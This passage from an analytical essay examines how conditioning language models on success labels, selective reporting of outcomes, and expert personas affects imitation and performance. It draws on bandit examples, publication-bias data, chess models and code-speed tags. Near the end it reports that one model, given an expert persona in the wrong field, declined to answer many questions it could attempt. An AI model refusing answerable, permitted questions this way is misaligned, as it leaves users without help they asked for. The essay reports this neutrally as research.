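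As a rough illustration of this reversal, suppose the 99 volatile machines all have the same payout distribution, taken from the middle of the range that Russo used. The behaviour policy then averages 0.504, and an imitator with faithful labels averages 0.507. The special machine exceeds a threshold of 0.8 in 92% of plays and a volatile machine in 30%, so an imitator with this threshold averages 0.512. With a threshold of 0.99, the special machine succeeds in 1.5% of plays and a volatile machine in 6.4%, so the imitator's average drops to 0.501, below the behaviour policy's 0.504.

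These changes are small because the special machine starts with only 1% of the plays, but repeating the process would enlarge them. Brun and Sun's convergence result applies to whatever reward the process uses, including a misleading one. With a threshold of 0.8, the imitator would eventually play only the special machine and average 0.9, while at 0.99 it would abandon that machine and average 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the general point that when outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high return favours actions with a high upper tail, whose average return need not be high.

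Ranking episodes can have the same effect even if nobody sets a threshold, as de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) show in *Follow the Winners*. Their method trains language-model agents by drawing small batches of past attempts and imitating the best few in each batch. They calculate that if returns contain normally distributed noise, this filter scores a noisy strategy as if its average return were closer to the cut-off than it is, which helps strategies below the cut-off and hurts those above it. Keeping a smaller fraction of each batch raises the cut-off, so more strategies benefit from noise. They note that this can encourage useful exploration when the noise reflects the agent's ignorance. When the noise reflects pure chance, the filter rewards lucky results as if they were informative.

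They tested the prediction on a slot machine that paid 10 on average and a distractor that paid 0 on average but varied far more. As the distractor became more variable, their method played the first machine less and less, until it was choosing at random. A version that weighted returns exponentially, much like the optimistic formula from control as inference, settled on the distractor fastest.

Strict filters did not cause this harm in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which every move has a fixed effect. Language models trained to imitate the best one or two of every five attempts learned about as well as models trained with standard algorithms. Imitating the best three of five worked at first, but performance later collapsed. When a batch had fewer than three successes, the method also imitated failures to make up the number. Strict selection can therefore be the safer choice unless chance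 affects the results, in which case it is risky.

### Asking for sound or spectacular results

These results predict that asking for a "sound" plan will lead to better advice than asking for a "spectacular" one. Many plans turn out reasonably well, and the reliable ones will appear most often among them. "Spectacular" works more like the threshold of 0.9, which excludes the steady plan because its payoff is never high enough. A description such as "a plan that kept the business profitable for ten years" resembles a moderate threshold. It could even work better than a perfectly faithful label, because it excludes most gambles but keeps steady plans.

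The label "sound" may also be less sensitive to luck than "spectacular", which nearly always refers to how things turned out. People often use "sound" for the quality of a decision, whatever its outcome, so a careful plan that failed because of a flood can still be sound.

Using a success threshold is reasonable if it matches what the user wants. Someone who needs a payoff above 0.9 and gets nothing from a smaller one should take the gamble, since the steady plan can never deliver it. An investor with small stakes in many companies may reasonably prefer a few huge successes to many modest ones. Most people who ask for business advice have only one set of savings, so a volatile plan's failures matter more to them.

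The prediction depends on premise 3, because it assumes that a model treats these adjectives as labels for outcomes and not just as requests for a certain tone.

### When text becomes a plan

The theory fits text generation unusually well if the text itself is judged. In Russo's treatment, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, so the model's choices fully determine the next state, and success depends on the finished text.

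This matters for models that learn to imitate successes imperfectly. They learn from the states that occur in successful episodes, but when they act, they have to deal with whatever states they meet. Russo bounds the resulting error as follows:

$$|\rho(\hat{\pi}) - \rho(\pi_+)| \le \sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the success rate, $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's learned policy, and $\Delta$ measures how much worse $\hat{\pi}$ predicts the actions in successful episodes than the exact imitator does. $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the exact imitator visits a state to how often that state appears in successful episodes. For text generation $M$ is 1, because an exact imitator writes each text as often as it appears among the successes, so better prediction of successful texts directly tightens the bound on the model's success rate.

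Once someone carries out a plan in an uncertain world, the two sets of states can differ. Suppose a fifth of new restaurants meet strong demand and the rest meet weak demand, whatever their owners do. If 90% succeed when demand is strong and 10% succeed when it is weak, 26% succeed overall. Strong demand then accounts for 69% of the success stories and weak demand for 31%. A new owner still has an 80% chance of meeting weak demand, so $M$ is 2.6. An exact imitator would still be safe, because it would do whatever successful owners did when demand was weak. A real model has fewer examples of that situation to learn from, and the bound on its error is 1.6 times as large as it would be if $M$ were 1.

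Writing the whole plan in advance can also lower the chance of success, because it turns the owners' reactions to demand into fixed instructions. Suppose every owner in the data expands when demand is strong and cuts costs when it is weak, and that the wrong response always fails. The success stories then contain an expansion 69% of the time. Someone who picks a success story at random and copies its response before knowing demand succeeds only 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the owners in the data. The filter doesn't cause the loss, since copying an owner picked from all the stories, failures included, would succeed only 10% of the time. The result is also consistent with Russo's theorem, which assumes that the imitator sees the same situation as the people it imitates.

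The guarantee can hold even when outcomes are random. If people wrote their plans in advance and then followed them exactly, each plan would be a finished text before chance affected whether it was labelled a success or a failure. Faithful labels already allow for this kind of chance. But memoirs and case studies mostly describe what people did as events unfolded, and they may leave out the events that made a decision sensible.

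An agent that acts step by step can avoid the problem by observing the result of each action before choosing the next. De Vries and colleagues model agents' tasks this way, in an environment that changes in uncertain ways and that the agent only partly observes. The environment's responses enter the text from outside, and training does not treat them as the model's own output. A chatbot that writes a restaurant plan in a single reply receives no such responses, but its plan can include separate instructions for strong and weak demand.

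## What missing failures in written records change

The theorems about imitating success assume a complete record, in which every episode appears with its outcome. Premise 2 is that written text is different because people report wins more often than losses. This is plausible, but leaving out failures does not by itself make the remaining successes luckier. The argument requires the more specific claim that people are more likely to record lucky successes than steady ones.

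### Two kinds of selective reporting

In an invented example, 2,000 people each try one of two strategies. Half follow a steady plan that succeeds 90% of the time, and half take a gamble that succeeds 30% of the time, so 60% succeed overall. Gambles make up 300 of the 1,200 successes, or 25%, so someone who copies the strategy of a randomly chosen successful person succeeds 75% of the time.

In Case A, people report every success but only one in ten failures, whichever strategy they used. In Case B, they report every failure and every gamble that pays off, but only one in ten steady successes, perhaps because a business that did reasonably well makes a dull story.

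| | Steady plan: reported successes and failures | Gamble: reported successes and failures | Apparent success rates | Gambles in the whole record | Gambles among reported successes | Success rate of someone who imitates the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 900 and 100 | 300 and 700 | 90% and 30% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Case A: missing failures | 900 and 10 | 300 and 70 | 98.9% and 81.1% | 29% | 25% | 75% |
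| Case B: missing steady successes | 90 and 100 | 300 and 700 | 47% and 30% | 84% | 77% | 44% |

In Case A, the imitator does exactly as well as with a complete record. The reason becomes clear when the ratio from Bayes' rule includes reporting. Let $r(a)$ be the probability that someone writes down a success achieved with action $a$. Among reported successes, the ratio of two actions is then

$$\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times \frac{Q(a)}{Q(b)} \times \frac{r(a)}{r(b)}$$

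where $\pi_0$ is the share of people who take an action and $Q$ is its success rate. If every success has the same chance of being reported, the last factor is 1. The chance that someone reports a failure does not appear in the formula at all.

Missing failures distort the apparent success rates. The steady plan succeeds three times as often as the gamble, but in the record it succeeds only 1.22 times as often. This harms readers who use the record to judge the odds, but not those who imitate the successes. Suppose a successful gamble pays 2 and a steady success pays 1. The steady plan is worth 0.9 on average and the gamble 0.6, but the reported rates would give 0.99 and 1.62, so a reader who calculated correctly from them would choose the gamble.

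Missing failures also lower the share of gambles in the record as a whole. Half of all attempts were gambles, but only 29% of the reported ones are, close to the 25% among successes. Selective reporting therefore already produces most of the shift away from gambles that a success prompt would otherwise produce. Someone who imitated the whole record would succeed about 73% of the time, and imitating only the successes would raise this to just 75%. A researcher who tested a model trained on such text might find that a claim of success in the prompt hardly changes the model's answers.

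Case B is much worse for the imitator, who succeeds less often than the original group. This is consistent with Russo's theorem, because the label has changed from "succeeded" to "succeeded and got written about". The effect is like setting a high success threshold, except that writers and publishers set it instead of the user. If equal numbers of people try each strategy, imitation lowers the success rate when a winning gamble is more than three times as likely to be written about as a steady success, because that outweighs the steady plan's threefold advantage in success rate.

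The worry about luck therefore applies only if reporting depends on the strategy or on how striking the win is, and a general shortage of reported failures is not enough to justify it.

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives a related rule for readers who see only successes. If a feature is more common among successes than in the whole population, people with the feature succeed more often than people without it. The rule requires a representative sample of successes and an accurate idea of how common the feature is overall. In Case A, a reader who knew that half of all attempts were gambles would see gambles in only a quarter of the success stories and correctly infer that gambles work less often. In Case B, the same reader would see gambles in 77% of the stories and infer that they work more often.

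Business writing may often be closer to Case B. Lifchits and colleagues describe bestsellers that study a handful of "excellent" or "great" companies, and an influential article about 39 "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars. They use a rough estimate that about one start-up in a thousand reaches that value, so the article covers only companies above an extreme threshold of success. They also point out that authors can choose examples to fit a theme. In their illustration, 6 of 17 successes share a feature, but an author who picks five successes can include four that have it. The feature then looks typical of success, although it is more common among failures. They acknowledge that nobody has surveyed how much business writing works this way.

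### What selected stories do to people's bets

Lifchits and colleagues tested whether such stories change readers' decisions when readers know that someone selected the examples. They recruited 1,650 people online and kept the 1,317 who passed comprehension checks. One group saw five founders who had graduated from college, another saw five who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both sets of founders came from the same five companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp).

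The experimenters deliberately made the stories weak evidence. They gave no reason why education should matter and stated that many unicorns had founders with the opposite educational background. They kept only participants who correctly answered that the examples had been chosen for the founders' education. Participants then bet on an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout from a representative database of start-ups, and would win a dollar if that founder's company became a unicorn.

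| Examples shown | Bet on the graduate | At least fairly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 87% | 85% |
| None | 47% | 74% |
| Five dropouts | 32% | 78% |

The two sets of true stories about the same companies moved participants' bets 55 percentage points apart. Many participants also made up causes for the pattern. Among those who saw graduates, 49% gave a causal explanation for their bet, and 85% of these favoured the graduate. Among those who saw dropouts, 32% gave one, and only 38% of these favoured the graduate. One participant suggested that the dropout "could be a visionary".

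The size of the effect partly reflects the design. Participants had to choose between two founders, so a slight change of opinion could reverse a bet, although the confidence ratings suggest that most were not guessing. They also had little financial reason to think hard, because the experimenters settled each bet with a random draw at odds of 1 in 500, which made the expected bonus a fifth of a cent.

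The experiment provides no direct evidence about language models, but it shows how selected stories can lead people to write more misleading text. Someone who reads about five dropouts and then writes an article on why dropouts are creative adds a causal claim to the record. A model trained on that record would learn from both the article and the stories.

### How much of science goes unreported

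Science offers the best measurements of selective reporting, because researchers can sometimes count the studies that were never published. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. If people reported the steady plan and the gamble at these rates, the apparent success rates would be 95% and 47%. The steady plan would then appear about twice as successful as the gamble instead of three times, a milder version of Case A.

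Other fields leave more failures out of their written records. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several estimates. In Fanelli's study of over 4,600 papers from many disciplines, the share reporting positive results stayed above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Franco and colleagues followed a set of publicly funded social science experiments and found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results (those that showed no effect). Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing before anyone knows the results. They found positive results in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

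Scheel's figures could reflect severe selection. As a rough estimate, if 44% of all psychology studies had positive results and all of those were published, positive results would make up 96% of published studies only if about one in thirty negative studies were published. The true selection is probably weaker. Researchers may use Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, and in ordinary studies they can try several analyses until one gives a positive result, so a failure is recorded as a success.

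Comparisons with preregistered studies, whose authors record their plans in advance, show the same pattern but smaller differences. According to *Preregistration in practice*, Toth and colleagues found positive results in 48% of preregistered studies and 66% of others, while Schäfer and Schwarz found 64% and 79%. Schäfer and Schwarz also found a median effect size of 0.16 in preregistered publications and 0.36 in the rest.

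The difference in size matters for Case B because it suggests that large effects reach print more easily than small ones. But selecting for statistical significance can also inflate reported effect sizes. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 and a small study measures it with a standard error of 0.2. By the usual standard, the result is significant only if the estimate is about 0.39 or more. This happens about 17% of the time, and the estimate is then, on average, about two and a half times the true effect. A large study with a standard error of 0.05 would almost always find a significant effect, and its estimate would usually be close to 0.2. If journals print only significant results, they can print the small study's estimate only when chance has exaggerated it.

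Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, combines such findings into a "null result gap", the difference between how often a field's literature presents its hypotheses as successful and how often they hold up. Chauhan puts these rates at about 92% and 36% for psychology, a gap of 56 percentage points, and roughly estimates gaps of 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology. The gap includes false successes as well as missing failures, because a published study that fails to replicate is not missing from the record. Chauhan also argues that automated research systems could amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18 as they search the literature, write up hypotheses and grade the results. But this factor is the product of three multipliers that Chauhan chose with other studies in mind, not a measurement of any such system.

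In one of Lee's examples, success claims depend on a flawed test. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 papers that applied machine learning to equations from fluid dynamics. They found that 93% claimed to beat conventional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak competitors. A model that imitated these papers would copy a bad comparison rather than luck.

The evidence from science is therefore strong for Case A but only suggestive for Case B. Science also has its own norms for what gets written up, so these rates may not apply to memoirs, blogs or forum posts.

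### Whether models inherit the bias

Lee hypothesizes that a model trained mainly on positive results learns a picture of science in which most experiments succeed, and may therefore misjudge which research directions are promising. To test this, Lee proposes giving models the starting information from 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking how likely each trial is to succeed, and comparing the answers with the results. A further test would add related trials to the prompt. Lee expects predictions to be worse when the prompt includes only successful related trials than when it includes no related trials.

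The most relevant evidence so far concerns the size of effects. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. But the predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Bickley.

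That factor is close to the ratio of the median effect in ordinary psychology papers (0.36) to the median effect in preregistered ones (0.16). A model that had learned typical effect sizes from the published literature would make roughly this error. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the two comparisons involve different kinds of studies.

A larger overestimate is harder to attribute to the literature. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 stand in for the participants in 156 published psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but at two to three times the size found in the human studies. Where the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68–83% of cases.

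Learning from a literature that omits failures cannot fully explain this apparently strong bias towards positive findings. The human effects in this comparison came from published papers, so a model that had only learned from the literature should have matched them, not doubled them. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models' data may be less noisy. If simulated participants differ from one another less than real people do, even a small average difference between groups will look large and significant.

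Evidence from medicine is thinner. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) cites an earlier finding that language models predict the success of clinical trials about as well as a specialised system but miss the negative ones, as we would expect if Lee's hypothesis were right. Koyun's own tests measure how much a model's squared error falls when the model is told which drug a trial tested. The best language model's error fell by 20%. This measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so it cannot show whether the predictions were too optimistic.

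*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that survivorship bias in the training text can become a systematic preference in the model. If failed companies performed worse than surviving ones, an average over only the survivors is too high. Whether this bias leads a model to prefer certain companies has to be tested separately.

None of these studies changed a model's training data, so they can't isolate the effect of selective reporting. An older experiment, *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (Gupta and MacAvaney, 2022), did so on a different task. It used MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions paired with passages that answer them. Its builders looked for each answer in about ten passages from a single search system and discarded the question if they found no answer. This removed 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions,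 though modern systems could find answers to about two thirds of a sample of the discarded questions.

In the development set, 47% of questions about numbers disappeared, compared with 28% of questions about places. Gupta and MacAvaney then simulated a stricter filter, which kept only training examples whose answer ranked near the top of the list. Models trained on this data performed up to 9.9% worse on test sets with more complete answers. The experiment shows that filtering out hard cases can make a model trained on the rest perform worse. It does not test whether missing failures lead a model to recommend lucky strategies, because finding a search result does not involve choosing a risky strategy that might succeed by luck.

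### Evidence against a general optimism

If selective reporting made models overestimate the chance of success everywhere, the bias should be visible in base models. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. It counted any excess over 100% as optimism, so answers of 70% and 45% would be 15 points too optimistic. Of 16 assistant models, 14 were optimistic on average, by between 4 and 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic.

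Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with assistant models built from them. Six of the base models leaned towards optimism and five towards pessimism, with scores from −33.7 to +16.1. Further training made all five Qwen models less optimistic and all four Llama models more optimistic. The split among the base models is hard to explain if the training text pushes every model towards optimism, although several of them often failed to give a usable answer, which makes their scores less reliable.

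Cho and Koshiyama measured whether models treat good and bad outcomes consistently, so the test can also miss a model that is badly wrong about how often things work. A model misled by missing failures might put the gamble's chance of success at 81% and its chance of failure at 19%, when the true chance of success is 30%. The test would find no bias because the two answers add up to 100%.

Two studies from October 2026 compared predictions with known results and found no general optimism. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five frontier models to predict how 269 ideas would change the score of a machine-learning program. The models that proposed the ideas were told to make half of them improve the score and half worsen it. The predictions were in the right direction for 69–82% of the ideas, and the average prediction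 was close to zero for ideas that changed nothing.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated the size of the changes. When the actual change was 2 units, the best model predicted about 1.2. This is weaker evidence against inflated expectations than it seems, because any sensible forecaster with incomplete information makes predictions that vary less than the outcomes. The reported figures also imply that for every unit by which a prediction differed from the average, the actual result differed by only about 0.6 to 0.8 units. The models therefore underestimated the largest changes, but the changes they predicted also tended to be smaller than predicted.

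*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models results from related biology experiments and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. The hypotheses concerned how drugs affect genes, which genes cancer cells need, and which genetic variants are linked to which traits. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities were too low overall and scored no better than answering 50% every time.

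A model that had learned from journals that nearly every hypothesis is true should have given estimates that were too high, not too low. However, Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true. True and false hypotheses were not balanced in the original data, and a low estimate might be reasonable for a randomly chosen drug and gene. The result suggests that models do not simply adopt the success rate of published papers, but it does not show that their estimates are too low for biology in general.

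### Failures that people do write down

One reason for these mixed results may be that people write about failure more than premise 2 suggests. Companies publish post-mortems of outages, customers complain, and programmers file bug reports. Medicine has public registries, and Koyun found 30,119 completed drug trials with results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. The registries are incomplete, and some sponsors comply with reporting rules better than others, but a model can learn from them about treatments that did not work.

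Some kinds of text even over-report failure. People rarely post on a programming help forum when their code works. Suppose users of such a forum reported every failure but only a tenth of their successes, whichever strategy they used. With the same steady plan and gamble, gambles would make up 79% of the record but still only 25% of the successes. A claim of success would therefore make an imitator gamble much less and succeed more often. Success prompts should help most where people mainly write about what went wrong, and least where they leave failures out.

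Stating the base rate can also help. Cho and Koshiyama found that the optimism disappeared when the question included the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, because every model repeated the figure. This shows that models can use a base rate they are given, but not that they will recall the right one when a user asks for a business plan.

Failure reports may also contain information that success stories lack. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues, who found that a language model predicted the results of chemical reactions more accurately after they added failed reactions to its training data.

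Adding the missing failures to the record would correct only some of the errors. In Case A, it would restore the true success rates, so a model that estimated the odds before recommending a strategy would do better. In Case B, the record already contains every failure. A reader who compared all the reports would see that the steady plan had a 47% success rate and the gamble only 30%, and would correctly choose the steady plan. Someone who imitated only the successes would still gamble 77% of the time, because conditioning on success discards the failures.

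## Whether words that assert success or expertise change performance

Selective records can mislead a model through a success prompt only if the prompt makes the model imitate the recorded successes. According to Premise 3, it does, because a claim of success acts as an outcome label. In return conditioning, a label works because training paired it with differences in behaviour, and an ordinary phrase works only if training did the same for it. If "written by an expert" appears equally often on good and bad work, a predictor can't use it to infer quality, even if a human reader finds its meaning clear.

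### How much a claim of expertise reveals

An invented example shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose 10% of the authors in a body of text are experts. Of the experts, 2% call themselves experts, and so do 1% of the other authors. Among 10,000 authors, 20 of the 1,000 experts make the claim, along with 90 of the 9,000 others. The chance that someone who makes the claim is an expert is therefore

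$$\frac{20}{20 + 90} \approx 18\%$$

A claim of expertise nearly doubles the chance that an author is an expert, but most people who make the claim are still not experts. If experts answer 90% of questions correctly and others answer 60%, a model that imitates the average author scores 63%, and one that imitates only authors who claim expertise scores 65%.

The claim multiplies the odds that its author is an expert by the ratio of how often experts make it to how often other people do. Here that ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9. Experts would have to make the claim nine times as often as other people to bring the chance of an expert author up to 50%.

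The effect also depends on the model's starting point. Developers train assistant models to answer well, so one might already answer as an expert would with a probability of 90%. The same claim would raise this to only 95%, while an equally informative claim of ignorance would lower it to 82%. A negative label can therefore change the performance of a model that already answers well more than a positive label can.

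Some confident phrases may even lower accuracy. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) inserted 50 expressions such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" into questions for language models. Accuracy was 7% lower with expressions of high certainty than with expressions of low certainty. The models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. The researchers also searched a popular training dataset and found that, on question-and-answer websites, words of certainty were associated with questions and words of uncertainty with answers. One possible reason is that people who need help often write things like "I'm sure I installed it correctly".

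### Ratings and results in chess

Chess is a good place to test labels because most game records already have them. In the standard text format, a few header lines before the moves give the players' names, their ratings, which describe skill, and the result, which is an outcome label. The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores.

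In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) trained the language model GPT-2 on 2.8 million chess games. The text of each game began with its result, and some also gave the players' ratings. When the model wrote new games, the higher-rated player won 70.9% of them, so it had learned that ratings and results go together. But both labels came before the moves, so the model could have matched them to each other without playing either side better. Noever and colleagues did not test whether asking for a win improved the winner's moves.

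A result header is also an unreliable way to prompt for good chess. The model writes both players' moves, so it can satisfy "White won" by writing blunders for Black.

Labels in the training text are not always enough for a prompt to change performance. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters on chess books, blogs and forums, and on about 20 million game records with their headers intact. They changed the ratings in the prompt and scored the model's next move using win rates from the data, a measure on which random moves would score about 50.

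| Rating in the prompt | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 ± 1.0 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 ± 0.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 ± 1.0 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 ± 1.0 |

The scores barely differ between the lowest ratings, held by beginners, and the highest, held by the best players in the world. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play in the same average way at every rating because their training did not emphasize the headers enough.

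Headers may have little effect on larger models. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continue human chess games under two kinds of header. One gave the players' true ratings and the time control, and the other presented every game as Magnus Carlsen (2900) against Garry Kasparov (2800). In games between players rated 900 to 1100, the model predicted the human move 44.6% of the time with the true header and 43.4% with the grandmaster header. The gap was also about one percentage point on several other sets of online games. It disappeared on a set of games played in person, perhaps because those players were stronger.

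The effect is in the direction we would expect if the header worked as a label, since grandmasters play differently from beginners. But overstating the player's rating by about 1,900 points changed the match rate by only about one percentage point. The model's input also included all the earlier moves, and a beginner's mistakes are strong evidence about the player regardless of the header. The test measures agreement with human moves, not playing strength, so the header could have changed many moves without changing the match rate much.

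Training can make a model respond to ratings. Siu and Istead built UniMaia, which combines a strong chess network with an adapted version of ChessGPT that reads the prompt. Many of its training prompts stated the players' ratings, and the training games covered a balanced range of skill levels. UniMaia's move probabilities shift smoothly as the rating in the prompt rises. ChessGPT therefore probably failed to use ratings because of how Feng and colleagues trained it, not because it was unable to read them.

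UniMaia's response to ratings also has limits that match those of its training. Lichess, the chess site that supplied the games, had a minimum rating of 600, and when a prompt asks for a rating far below that, UniMaia partly goes back to stronger play. Two instructions that mean the same thing can also produce different results when only one resembles the wording used in training. After the first moves of the Sicilian Defence, "Play the Alapin Sicilian" makes the correct move the most likely one, but "Open with the Alapin Sicilian" makes it only the second most likely. About a third of the instruction templates used in training began with "Play", and none began with "Open".

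### A chess model that cannot be asked to play badly

The clearest test of premise 3 in chess comes from CHSM8 (Badanin, 2026), a chess model that takes a free-text description of a playing style. Badanin first trained it on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. Language models then described how one side had played in about 30 million cases, all involving players rated at least 2200. Their input was the moves and measured features of the game, without the players' names or the result. CHSM8 learned to predict a player's moves from these descriptions.

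The model follows descriptions of style closely. When prompted to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 94% of its games, compared with 13% without the prompt.

Asking CHSM8 to play well or badly did not change its strength. Without a prompt, it was rated 1794 over 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to limited strength. Its rating stayed within the margin of error of that figure even when it was told to "play like an 800 rated player" or "play badly on purpose". Badanin explains that no description in training was paired with weak play. The text encoder that reads the prompts had been trained on ordinary language, but nothing had connected the idea of playing badly to any moves.

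Prompts that named concrete bad habits did lower the rating. "Move instantly without thinking and ignore every threat" lowered it to 1605, and "bring your queen out early and push random pawns" to 1637. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1605 would score about 25% against one rated 1794. The model could play worse, but only when the prompt described the kind of behavior its training descriptions had covered.

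CHSM8 was also trained with prompts such as "play like" followed by a top player's name, and the names had a real but small effect. In games that Badanin had kept out of training, the model's first choice matched the player's actual move 56.2% of the time with the right name, 55.0% with another player's name and 54.7% without a prompt. The standard error is about 0.2 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Top players choose the same move in most positions, so the name can change few of the model's choices. An accurate label for an author may likewise have little effect on the answer to a question that most competent authors would answer the same way.

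The accuracy of the descriptions mattered more than their number. Two language models, Gemma-4-31B and Apertus-v1.5-70B, wrote the first descriptions. Apertus described nearly every game as an attack on the king with pawn moves, trades and sacrifices. Its descriptions contradicted the game 16.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Gemma's. Badanin trained models on equal numbers of games with each set of descriptions, then measured how much better they predicted moves when given the right description than when given a wrong one. By this measure, the Apertus descriptions carried four to five times less information.

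Praise in ordinary text may resemble the Apertus descriptions. If sellers call nearly every plan proven and nearly every author a leading expert, those words no longer distinguish good work from bad. Training a model on more of this text would not make them a better sign of quality.

### Speed tags in code

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* that an accurate outcome label can have a large effect. They collected nearly 78,000 pairs of programs, each made up of a programmer's solution to a competition problem and a faster solution the same programmer submitted later. They tagged each faster program by its speed, with "10/10" for the fastest tenth of solutions to that problem, "9/10" for the next tenth and so on. They trained a model to write the faster program from the slower one and the tag, then asked for "10/10" on new problems. This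 is return conditioning with ten levels, and the paper cites *Decision Transformer* as one of its inspirations. DeepMind trained AlphaCode with a similar tag for correct solutions.

The table compares CodeLlama 13B trained with and without tags on the same pairs. A program that was wrong or slower than the original counts as a speed-up of 1.

| Training and number of attempts | Correct and at least 10% faster | Average speed-up | Correct |
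|---|---|---|---|
| No tags, one attempt | 12.8% | 1.52× | 55.4% |
| "10/10" tag, one attempt | 32.0% | 2.95× | 38.6% |
| No tags, best of eight | 43.8% | 2.71× | 75.5% |
| "10/10" tag, best of eight | 66.6% | 5.65× | 71.0% |

The tag roughly doubled the average speed-up, but fewer programs were correct. With one attempt, 83% of the tagged model's correct programs were at least 10% faster than the original, compared with only 23% of the untagged model's. The untagged model often made safe changes that achieved little.

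The model likely made more errors because the fastest solutions require bigger changes, which it imitates less reliably. The tag itself did not select for faulty programs, because every program in the training pairs had passed its tests.

The training mattered far more than the words. When Shypula and colleagues instructed the original CodeLlama 13B to improve a program, it produced a correct and faster version 0.4% of the time. Training without tags on about 4,000 of the best pairs gave an average speed-up of 1.43× with one attempt, about half the speed-up with the tag.

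Shypula and colleagues also kept luck from affecting the labels by measuring speed in a simulated processor that gives the same result every time. On a real computer, the time a program takes depends on what else the machine is doing. When they timed 500 pairs of identical programs this way, the second program in each pair appeared to be 1.12 times as fast on average, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speed-up of 1.91×. Tags based on such timings would have given some of the "10/10" scores to ordinary programs that ran when the machine was less busy. Few labels in ordinary text have had chance removed in this way. A billionaire founder's fortune, for example, is a single result that luck may have affected.

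### Expert personas on assistant models

Expert personas are the most common prompts of this kind, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended them in their user guides. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested them on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered 198 questions from GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) and 300 from MMLU-Pro (engineering, law and chemistry), both difficult multiple-choice exams. It answered every question 25 times with each prompt.

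Some prompts called the model a world-class expert in a particular field. Others described it as a layperson, a young child or a "4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's score. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 10 percentage points. Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model, and a few odd results are to be expected among dozens of comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas did not significantly help five of the six models. All five expert personas helped the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised its score by about 9 points, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such benefit.

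Low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, all three did so for o4-mini, and the toddler persona did so for GPT-4o. The example with authors predicts this difference between expert and low-knowledge personas if the model already tries to answer as an expert would. The difference also fits a simpler explanation, that the model plays whatever part the prompt assigns, which can make its answers worse but cannot add to its knowledge.

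Another result supports the second explanation. When prompted to act as an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. If the model had treated the persona as evidence that it was writing a successful answer, it would have had no reason to refuse.

The tests used a standard opening instruction that calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the baseline already contained a mild claim of competence. The experiment shows that an expert persona adds little to such a claim, but it doesn't show that claims of competence have no effect.

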